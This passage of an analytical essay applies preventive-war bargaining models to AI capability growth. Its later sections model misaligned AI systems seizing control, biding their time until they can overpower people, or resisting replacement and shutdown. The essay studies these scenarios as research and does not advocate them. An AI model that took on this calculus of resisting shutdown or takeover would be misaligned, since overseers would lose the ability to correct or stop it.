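Tingley thought people would move closer to the predictions as they came to understand the game. He also ran the longer version with a game theory class, with some students playing before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 per cent more likely to reject the first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more. Players could also learn over 22 attempts, whereas few governments decide that many times whether to start a preventive war.

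### Varying the size of the shift

Tingley kept the shift at 0.4 throughout. *Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang 2023) varied it in a two-stage game. In each stage, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player accepts or fights. Between stages, the odds move towards the rising player. There were fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could commit to a later offer. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars, provided the rising player's first offer was large enough. These results, including the condition on the first offer, fit the models.

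They also found that communication and repeated play made war less likely. The effect of communication is hard to explain with the models, because both sides already know everything and an unenforceable promise should not change what the declining side expects. The effect of repeated play seems to contradict Tingley's result, but in his game power shifted once per pair and a longer future only prolonged B's weakness. Players who repeat the whole game can presumably punish a partner who exploited them the last time.

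*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) separated the effects of commitment problems and private information, the two main explanations for war. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference to that rate. This supports Powell's view that wars need not come from uncertainty, at least among people who know exactly how the odds will change.

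Experimenters are starting to let players influence the power shift. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment in which closer economic ties enlarge the prize but also speed up the rising side's growth. The declining side can slow that growth with sanctions. They expect preventive war at a medium level of integration. At a high level, they expect the threat of severe sanctions to restrain the rising side and keep the peace.

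### Expected power in the statistics

Statistical studies of real wars need a measure of what leaders expected, because a declining side acts on its forecast of future power. Counts of past armies or factories don't measure that forecast. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its forecasts in place of observed power. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start one against it.

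Bell and Johnson's result is what the bargaining models directly predict, and it is the best general evidence that the mechanism works outside the laboratory. It is still a correlation, and it uses a forecast made with modern data and methods as a stand-in for what governments believed at the time. It also concerns the direction of the effect. It does not test whether there is a threshold like d/(1 − d), or whether a fast shift is worse than a slow one of the same size.

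In *Unfair Fights*, Schub argued that a smaller shift is enough to cause preventive war when the two sides begin very unequal, and he reported statistical tests that support this. Under Krainin's condition, a rise of a given size is likewise more dangerous when the rising side starts out weak, though the difference disappears as the sides approach perfect patience.

### Twelve shifts between great powers

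Counting wars across many pairs of states does little to explain why one shift ends in war and another doesn't. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, compared twelve shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. In each, one side's economic output changed by at least 20 per cent relative to its rival's over about a decade, and the declining side's planners saw the rising side as their main enemy in the region. Unlike many earlier case studies, Lee's chose cases without regard to whether war followed.

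Lee's explanation is the declining side's military strategy. An army with a manoeuvre strategy tries to paralyse the enemy by going around or through the front line to reach the enemy's command and communications, as Germany did to France in 1940. An army with an attrition strategy wears down the enemy's main force in battle after battle.

His argument fits the bargaining model well. Leaders who adopt a manoeuvre strategy expect a short, cheap war, and so a lower d. The strategy stops working once the rival has enough troops to fill the gaps in its defences, so a modest economic decline can mean a large fall in the chance of winning. It also depends on surprise, so the rising side cannot see how strong its opponent really is and offers too little.

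| Declining side's strategy | Declining side started a war | Rising side started a war | No war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All five declining states with a manoeuvre strategy attacked, as Lee predicted. His other hypothesis, that shifts pass peacefully when the declining side has only an attrition strategy, failed in five of seven cases. Lee counts a case as explained if a theory predicts both whether war came and who started it. By this measure, his theory explains seven of the twelve cases, while three rival theories explain four, three and two, with Organski's theory of power transitions explaining the fewest. But a rule that the declining side always attacks would have been right in six cases, so considering strategy adds only one.

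The twelve tests are also not fully separate. Eight of the ten wars were part of the two world wars, and in 1914 Germany appears both as a declining side attacking Russia and as a rising side attacking France and Britain. Attacks by the rising side fit poorly with both the bargaining models and Lee's account, because a side that is growing stronger usually gains by waiting.

The decision to fight might also lead to the choice of strategy, since a government that wants a war will look for a way to win it. Lee replies that armies have fought wars of attrition throughout history, which they would hardly have done if they could get a better strategy whenever they wanted one. This shows that wanting a manoeuvre strategy is not enough to get one, but a government set on war may still look harder for one.

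Since every case had to pass the same 20 per cent threshold, the sample cannot show whether faster shifts are more dangerous. Lee also left out shifts after 1945 because of nuclear weapons. He lists two such shifts, the relative decline of the United States between 1946 and 1961 and that of the Soviet Union between 1970 and 1985. Neither led to a war between the two countries, as we would expect from Krainin's result if leaders thought that war would destroy more than half of what they were disputing.

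### Declining democracies

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, offered another explanation, based on type of government. He found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of government.

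The pattern holds in Lee's 12 cases. Britain and republican France were the declining side in five and never attacked. In the other seven, the declining side was not a democracy by the end of the period, and it attacked in six. Every state with a manoeuvre strategy is among those seven. Strategy and type of government therefore each correctly predict whether the declining side attacked in 11 cases, and 12 cases are too few to separate their effects. The exception for strategy is Austria-Hungary, which attacked in 1914 without a manoeuvre strategy. The exception for type of government is Russia, an autocracy that let Germany overtake it between 1870 and 1890.

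Fearon's and Powell's models have no variable for democracy, but democracy could affect the variables they do have. Ripsman and Levy, whose study of British and French appeasement in the 1930s Tingley quotes, thought that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons and so have less reason to act now against a future threat. A low discount factor (δ) has the same effect in the models. If Debs and Monteiro are right about Iraq in 2003, a democracy has since started a preventive war, though against a much weaker state that was not a rival for its position.

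### A rival account of the motive

All of these studies assume that the prospect of decline gives a state a reason to fight. Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, disagreed. They argued that if both sides can foresee a shift, the rising side will ask for more as it grows, and the declining side will grant it. Grievances should therefore not pile up until they cause a great war, and nothing special should happen when the rising side catches up. In their model, wars result from how the two sides judge the risks of fighting as the odds change. The rising side is generally readier to fight if it is more willing to gamble, is less satisfied with what it has and expects to lose less in a war.

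A simple example shows how attitudes to risk can matter. Suppose the rising side likes gambling and values a share x of the territory at x². At even odds, fighting is worth as much to it as holding 0.71 of the territory for certain. If the other side is indifferent to risk, fighting is worth 0.5 to it. Together they want 1.21, so no division satisfies both unless they count the costs of war as at least 0.21. Once the rising side's chance of winning reaches 0.9, the excess is only 0.05. In this example the danger depends on what the odds are now, and it makes no difference how fast they are changing. (Powell's remedy of drawing lots would work here too, if each side trusted the other.)

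Kim and Morrow also offered an explanation for why great wars have often followed great shifts in power. They argued that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so shifts in power cause only small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. If Kim and Morrow are right, we can learn little from the destruction of those wars about the d that leaders expected when they chose to fight.

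Levy takes the opposite view, arguing that power is the main issue in a preventive war and the particular dispute is secondary. He notes that historians have found "better now than later" reasoning behind many decisions for war, which counts against the claim that a power shift supplies no motive at all. But leaders who say such things may also have other motives, and under either view, war is more likely when its costs are low and leaders are willing to take risks.

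### What the record leaves out

Most tests measure power by economic output or military resources, while the models are about the chance of winning. How one is converted into the other matters a great deal. Suppose one of two equal states grows by 20 per cent relative to the other, the smallest change that Lee accepts. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output, the growing state's chance rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. Under Powell's and Krainin's conditions, even perfectly patient sides are then certain to fight only if war would destroy less than about 4 per cent of the prize. If the chance depends on the cube of output, it rises to 0.63 and the limit is about 12 per cent. Nobody knows which rule is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs from one war to another.

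Large, rapid shifts are also uncommon. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such economic shifts "exceedingly rare", which is consistent with Powell's count of yearly changes. Statistical results about typical shifts therefore provide little evidence about extreme ones.

Deterrence keeps other cases out of the historical record. If the threat of attack stops a state from arming, as Debs and Monteiro argue it can, neither a power shift nor a war occurs. If a state's rivals cannot detect an arms programme, they attack equally often whether or not there is one. In data from many such pairs of states, arming and war would be uncorrelated, even though the fear of arming caused every war.

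Both sides in all of these wars and experiments were human. Tingley's students often accepted a share when the model predicted they would fight, and Abbink's players kept the peace more often when they could talk. These departures from the model may depend on a dislike of gambling or a readiness to believe promises. A non-human opponent might not have these tendencies, and people might not show them when facing one.

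## 2008 to 2026: how smoothly AI capability grows, and whether power follows

In the bargaining models, the danger of war depends on how a side's chance of winning changes over time. Writers on AI mostly argue about how quickly AI systems get better at tasks. That argument goes back to 2008, and we can now check parts of it against measurements. But we can infer little about war from a forecast of capability until we know how capability affects a side's chance of winning.

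### Fast does not mean sudden

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats continuity separately from speed. A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through every intermediate level, and discontinuous if it skips some.

Definitions of AI takeoff speed vary widely. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines speed by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years,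 roughly six times the recent rate.

Growth can be continuous and still very fast. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away, but the slopes are still steep. If AI moved through every level of ability in ten months, the takeoff would be continuous and fast. A takeoff could also be discontinuous and slow, if AI stalled for twenty years, skipped a level and stalled again.

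For war, as Krainin found, the total time that a rise in power takes matters more than its smoothness.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* records a debate from late 2008 over whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, which the two debaters called "foom". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, so one project might get far ahead of all the others. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected progress to come from many projects that copy and trade with one another, as it has in the rest of the economy.

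Christiano defended the gradualist view in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers the post's later history. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. He thought history mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

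The best argument Christiano knew for a fast takeoff was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A modest change in the brain gave humans an overwhelming advantage, so perhaps AI will be of little use until it crosses a similar threshold. He replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI useful. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

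Much of this disagreement is about the years before AI reaches human level. If Christiano is right, governments will see large changes coming and have time to bargain over them, but if Yudkowsky is right, they may have very little warning.

### Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, tried to quantify the gradualist view by estimating how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year to arrange.

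His model is based on "effective compute", the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. It grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. In the full report, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that training the 100 per cent AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20 per cent AI.

If human effort alone increased effective compute about threefold a year, closing that gap would take around eight years. A more careful model of human investment raises this to twelve. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks can also do some of the work of improving AI, and including that work lowers the estimate to five years. When Davidson allowed for uncertainty about all the inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and another tenth above 12.5.

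In Davidson's model, capability improves continuously with research effort, but he still gave about a 15 per cent chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year. His main reason for thinking a takeoff might take longer than five years is that AI may be far better suited to some tasks than to others. In that case, AI could automate the first fifth of tasks long before it could do the rest.

The model's accuracy depends on the assumed size of the gap, which Davidson thought could be anywhere from 10 times to 100 million times as much effective compute. The model also leaves out delays in putting AI to use, which matter a great deal for power.

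### Abilities that seemed to appear overnight

For a time, language models looked like evidence that AI capability grows in sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, and nobody could predict them from the smaller models' performance.

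In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced most of these jumps to how the tests were scored. Many of the tests gave credit only for a fully correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the models' scores rose smoothly with size. They could also produce apparent jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough measure.

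The effect is easy to reproduce with a task that takes ten steps, all of which have to go right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability appeared suddenly somewhere above 0.8. The critics largely won the argument about what causes the jumps, and the early examples are now weak evidence that the underlying skill grows in leaps. But the right-hand column is sometimes the one that matters, because some tasks, such as entering a password, require a completely correct answer.

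### The measured pace in 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

By early 2026, models were outgrowing the tasks METR used to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But METR had few very long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

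The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

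A steady doubling time can also hide uneven progress. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continue to improve exponentially on some tasks but are weaker where success requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none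 of the designs useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, which do not include choosing a good research question.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures suggest steady growth, with at most a modest acceleration.

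### Is AI research speeding itself up?

METR found a much larger acceleration inside Anthropic. Its researchers had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

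METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, with wide uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and growth before the comparison date may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR gave little weight to staff estimates that AI made them up to 12 times faster, because staff made these estimates with little thought and a faster employee does not make a company faster by the same factor.

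OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November edition, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone in everyday work rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says that people remain central to the work. The mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to hand over.

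The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmarks mislead. He calculates that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply. He uses almost no data from Anthropic, because it has released less detail. His criticism applies most strongly to anyone who reads a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because performance on real tasks could start lower and still speed up.

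These findings fit a continuous rise in capability that has probably become faster, at least on tasks with checkable answers. In the bargaining models, faster growth shortens the time in which the declining side can be compensated. If one side's chance of winning is set to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the discount rate is 5 per cent a year and war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is certain when the rise takes less than 4.8 years. Peace is therefore possible if the rise takes eight years, but not if research doubles its pace and the rise takes four. Faster research has this effect only if power speeds up along with capability.

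### Smooth capability, uneven power

Power depends on who would win a conflict, and a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the outcome. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes ten steps, each of which must work. Improving each step's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the whole attack's chance from 0.35 to 0.60, as the table above shows. If winning the conflict depended on that attack alone, this improvement would increase power by 0.25, the threshold above which patient sides cannot keep the peace when war destroys a fifth of the prize. If the attacker can retry failed steps, the chance of success rises less steeply with skill.

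Even without any such chain, steady growth in strength does not produce steady growth in power. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, rates nations on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare themselves. On this scale, only the gap between two players matters:

| Rising side's lead, in rating points | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| −400 | 0.09 |
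| −200 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |

If the rising side starts 400 points behind and gains 100 points a year on its rival, its chance of winning never changes by more than 0.14 in a year, which would pass Powell's test for a single period. After four years, however, the two sides are level, and a 0.5 chance of winning four years away is worth 0.41 today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. That is 0.32 more than the rising side's present chance of 0.09, so Krainin's condition holds and war is certain. If the rising side gains only 25 points a year, its growth is just as smooth, but the condition never holds.

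Power can also change when capability does not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has High and Critical levels for hacking ability. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated a new model as High for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The two decisions came seven months apart, in a year when the broad indices of capability rose at close to their usual rate.

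This does not prove that hacking ability jumped, because a smooth rise would also cross any fixed threshold eventually. OpenAI's response matters more for power. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). If OpenAI admitted a government's hackers to that group, or if a thief copied the model, the government or the thief would gain power within days, although the model would be the same. A country that relied on the model would lose power just as quickly if OpenAI withdrew access.

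Unreleased advances cause a similar difficulty. Mowshowitz notes that, judging by the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models shows a general acceleration instead. A rival who sees only public releases therefore learns of the shift late and all at once. Debs and Monteiro showed that much depends on whether a rival can detect arming in time, and here the laboratory's strongest systems are the hardest to observe.

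### How large a lead is decisive?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued against the view that a gradual takeoff would keep any one project from pulling far ahead. He considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then.

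Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies in the American project. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a soft takeoff would give one AI project or one AI a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world.

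In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew part of this because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project holds 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster and the project still holds only 300 such ideas, its lead shrinks to less than four months. Keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff is therefore very hard when most progress comes from public discoveries.

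Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 4 months to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads are common at the start. He also thought the advantage could survive if about 30 per cent of the important research happened inside one company. METR's findings bear on this condition because a laboratory that withholds its results, and whose own AI systems do much of its research, depends less on public discoveries than his revised model assumes. But OpenAI's agents are improving too, and a lead shrinks if rivals speed up by as much.

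In the bargaining models, a shift in power much smaller than a decisive advantage can cause war. If two sides are patient and evenly matched, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a single jump in one side's chance of winning to above 0.75 rules out peace. Even if Kokotajlo's critics are right that no project will be able to take over the world, a lead could be large enough to provoke a rival into attacking.

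### Friction and defence

There is a good case that power will lag behind capability. Davidson distinguished a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. If people keep control of AI, he thought its actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of economic tasks, though he was not confident about this.

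The length of the rise matters in Krainin's model. Suppose again that one side starts with a 0.3 chance of winning, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. If that side's power rises over three years, war is certain when its chance of winning ends above about 0.64. If the rise takes ten years, the threshold is about 0.91.

Much of what AI does well may also have little to do with winning wars. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but such a proof does not strengthen an army. Armies need factories, fuel and trained people, which faster research does not immediately supply.

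Defence can absorb some of the rest. In the rating example, power depends on the gap between the sides, so it doesn't change if both gain 100 points a year. A model that finds software weaknesses can help the owner repair them as well as help an attacker use them. Kokotajlo himself pointed out that the Industrial Revolution always had several leading nations, which kept each other in check. This protection depends on both sides having comparable systems at about the same time, which access limits and secret models may prevent.

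Delaying the rise in power without slowing it does not remove the danger of war. Suppose that institutions hold one side's chance of winning at 0.3 for three years, then the obstacles fall away and it rises to 0.6 within one year. As in Krainin's delayed wars, a peaceful deal is possible at first but becomes impossible after a little over two years, while the chance of winning is still 0.3. In this model, friction prevents war by making the rise more gradual. If capability builds up behind an obstacle and people then put it to use all at once, power may grow faster than capability did.

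Regulation, caution and slow decisions limit what AI does as long as people decide where to use it. But Davidson thought AI's impact could increase very suddenly if the systems were misaligned, meaning that their goals conflicted with those of the people they affect. Misaligned systems might accept these limits until they collectively realised that they could overpower humanity.

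## 2022 to 2026: the model applied to bargains between people and AI systems

People who make a deal with a misaligned AI system face the same problem as a state with a rising neighbour. The deal may suit both sides now, but the AI may be able to demand more later. Goldstein develops this comparison in his article on war between people and AI, published online in *AI & Society* in July 2025.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked why highly capable AI systems would ever fight if a settlement would leave all of them better off. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of work that people do.) Like Fearon, they named private information and commitment problems as causes. They added miscoordination, in which each side binds itself in advance to terms that the other has ruled out.

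They also considered the hopeful possibility that AI systems might make more believable promises than governments can. One system could let another inspect a copy of it, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But early in a takeoff, AI systems may be able to start a war before they can prove their intentions, and a system that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Clifton and colleagues also warn that a partial improvement in credibility could make things worse, because a side that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

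### Why Goldstein expects power to shift

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. He argues that these systems will gain power relative to people, so people may attack while still ahead, or the AI systems may foresee this and strike first.

He gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow. The first is scaling laws, the finding that a language model's accuracy improves by a predictable amount each time its developers multiply the data or computing power used to train it. Companies have a financial incentive to keep spending on both. The second is that new abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, as Yudkowsky expected.

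The arguments from scaling laws, sudden abilities and self-improvement all concern capability, and Goldstein assumes that power will follow. The scaling laws support a smooth, foreseeable rise in capability, which is all that a preventive war requires. The argument from sudden abilities has weakened, because researchers have traced most of the early examples to strict scoring. The argument from self-improvement has strengthened, at least for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

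Goldstein thinks large shifts and fast shifts are both dangerous. He cites Levy's argument that a declining state treats the speed of a shift as a sign of how far behind it will end up. A fast shift also leaves less time to build up strength, find allies or come to terms with the rival.

### Would gradual growth be safe?

Goldstein also writes that the sudden shifts in power that new abilities bring may be among the most dangerous. His reason is that, according to Fearon's 1996 paper, rational sides may still be able to prevent war reliably when power shifts continuously. A reader could easily conclude that gradual growth is safe, though Goldstein doesn't say so.

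Fearon's result does not support that conclusion. His continuity condition concerns how power responds to a concession, while Goldstein discusses growth from research and investment. Goldstein's historical examples of sudden shifts, taken from Levy, do not settle the matter either. They include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the army reforms it was due to finish by 1917, which are projects that take years and that rivals can see coming.

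Krainin's condition is the better test, because it applies to growth over time. To see what it implies, we need some numbers, and the following ones are invented. Let AI's chance of winning a war against people be 0.05 today and 0.9 when its rise is complete, and let war destroy 30 per cent of everything in dispute. War is then certain if the rise takes fewer years than

T = (1/r) × ln[0.9 / (0.05 + 0.3/0.7)] ≈ 0.63/r

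where r is the yearly discount rate. The limit is about 12.6 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 3.2 years at 20 per cent. It changes a great deal with the assumed cost of war:

| Share of the value that war destroys | War certain if the rise takes less than (5% discount rate) | War certain if the rise takes less than (20% discount rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.4 years | 8.6 years |
| 0.3 | 12.6 years | 3.2 years |
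| 0.4 | 4.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.46 or more | never certain | never certain |

If the rise is spread evenly over five years and the two sides renegotiate every week, each week adds about a third of a percentage point to AI's chance of winning. That is far below the 43-point jump that Powell's one-period test for war requires, but at a 5 per cent discount rate war is still certain. At 20 per cent, a peaceful deal exists, though the sides may not reach it. If the AI makes all the offers, people will fight over any steady rise that takes less than about 35 years at 5 per cent, or about nine years at 20 per cent.

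In this example, if AI's chance of winning never rises above about 0.48, the condition fails no matter how fast that chance rises. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capability and the use of AI to improve AI. Limiting the rate helps here only if the rise then takes longer than the number of years in the table, but limiting the final level of power works at any speed.

Nobody can supply real values for these inputs, for reasons Goldstein gives in his discussion of private information. A score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into a chance of victory. People and AI systems have never fought a war, and the weapons might be very different from any used before. AI systems also often behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training.

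As with slow shifts between states, such doubt weakens the case for an early attack. If people think AI's chance of winning is as likely to stall at 0.05 as to reach 0.9, its expected final value is 0.475, and no speed of growth makes war certain. People would also gain by waiting to see which happens.

### Who is declining?

In the example, people are the declining side. For them, fighting today is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 of the whole future flow, and fighting after the AI's rise would be worth 0.07.

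An individual AI system may also be losing power, even while AI in general gains it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI company owns its systems and can turn them off or retrain them. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system will achieve less of what it wants if it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist while it can.

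Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system has a 0.05 chance of winning a war today and that war again destroys 30 per cent of the disputed revenue. Fighting is then worth 3.5 per cent of the total value of present and future revenue to the system. After it is replaced, it can neither win nor do any damage, so people would lose nothing by breaking a promise to reward it later. They therefore have to pay it in full before the replacement. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that takes 9 per cent of the disputed revenue until then if the replacement is ten years away, and 72 per cent if it is one year away. If the replacement is less than about eight and a half months away, even all of the revenue until then is too little, and the system fights.

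People would do better to delay the replacement than to fight this war. But the calculation assumes that the system loses everything when its owner replaces it. If the system only wants some goal achieved, it may be content with a successor that has the same goal. An AI system is therefore a declining power only if it expects its successors to have different goals, as they will if the owner is replacing it because of its goals.

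*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the AI's choice without any bargaining. The AI receives a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running, but people may shut it down in any period. It can instead seize control at the start, lose a one-off amount of reward and then run forever. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of shutdown is 0.01 per period and the discount factor is 0.99. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 minus the one-off loss, so the AI seizes control if the loss is below about 49.

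Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes conflict look more attractive than it would be for an AI of roughly human power. If a failed takeover leads to shutdown but has no other downside, the AI needs a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. But if people shut down a cooperating AI with a probability of 0.1 per period, cooperating is worth only about 9, and a 9 per cent chance of success is enough. Frequent replacement can therefore give even a fairly weak system a reason to fight.

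Saklakov concludes that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because people who foresee a takeover will try to shut it down first. His model fixes the probability of shutdown in advance, but people could offer to lower it. If that probability were zero, cooperating would be worth 100 to the AI, and it would not fight. However, the AI would have to believe the offer, and Salib and Goldstein argue that people cannot credibly promise to keep honouring an AI's right not to be shut down as AI becomes more capable.

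The two kinds of decline therefore require promises from different sides. If people are declining, the AI has to promise restraint, and the techniques that Clifton and colleagues describe might help if people could verify that a copy of the AI was genuine. If a particular system is declining, people have to promise not to replace it. People cannot offer copies of themselves for inspection, and no company can show an AI system what its future managers will decide.

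### Cheap shutdown and hidden strength

In the model so far, war destroys the same share of the disputed value whenever it happens. But while AI is weak, people may be able to end the dispute by switching it off, which would destroy much less than a war against a strong AI.

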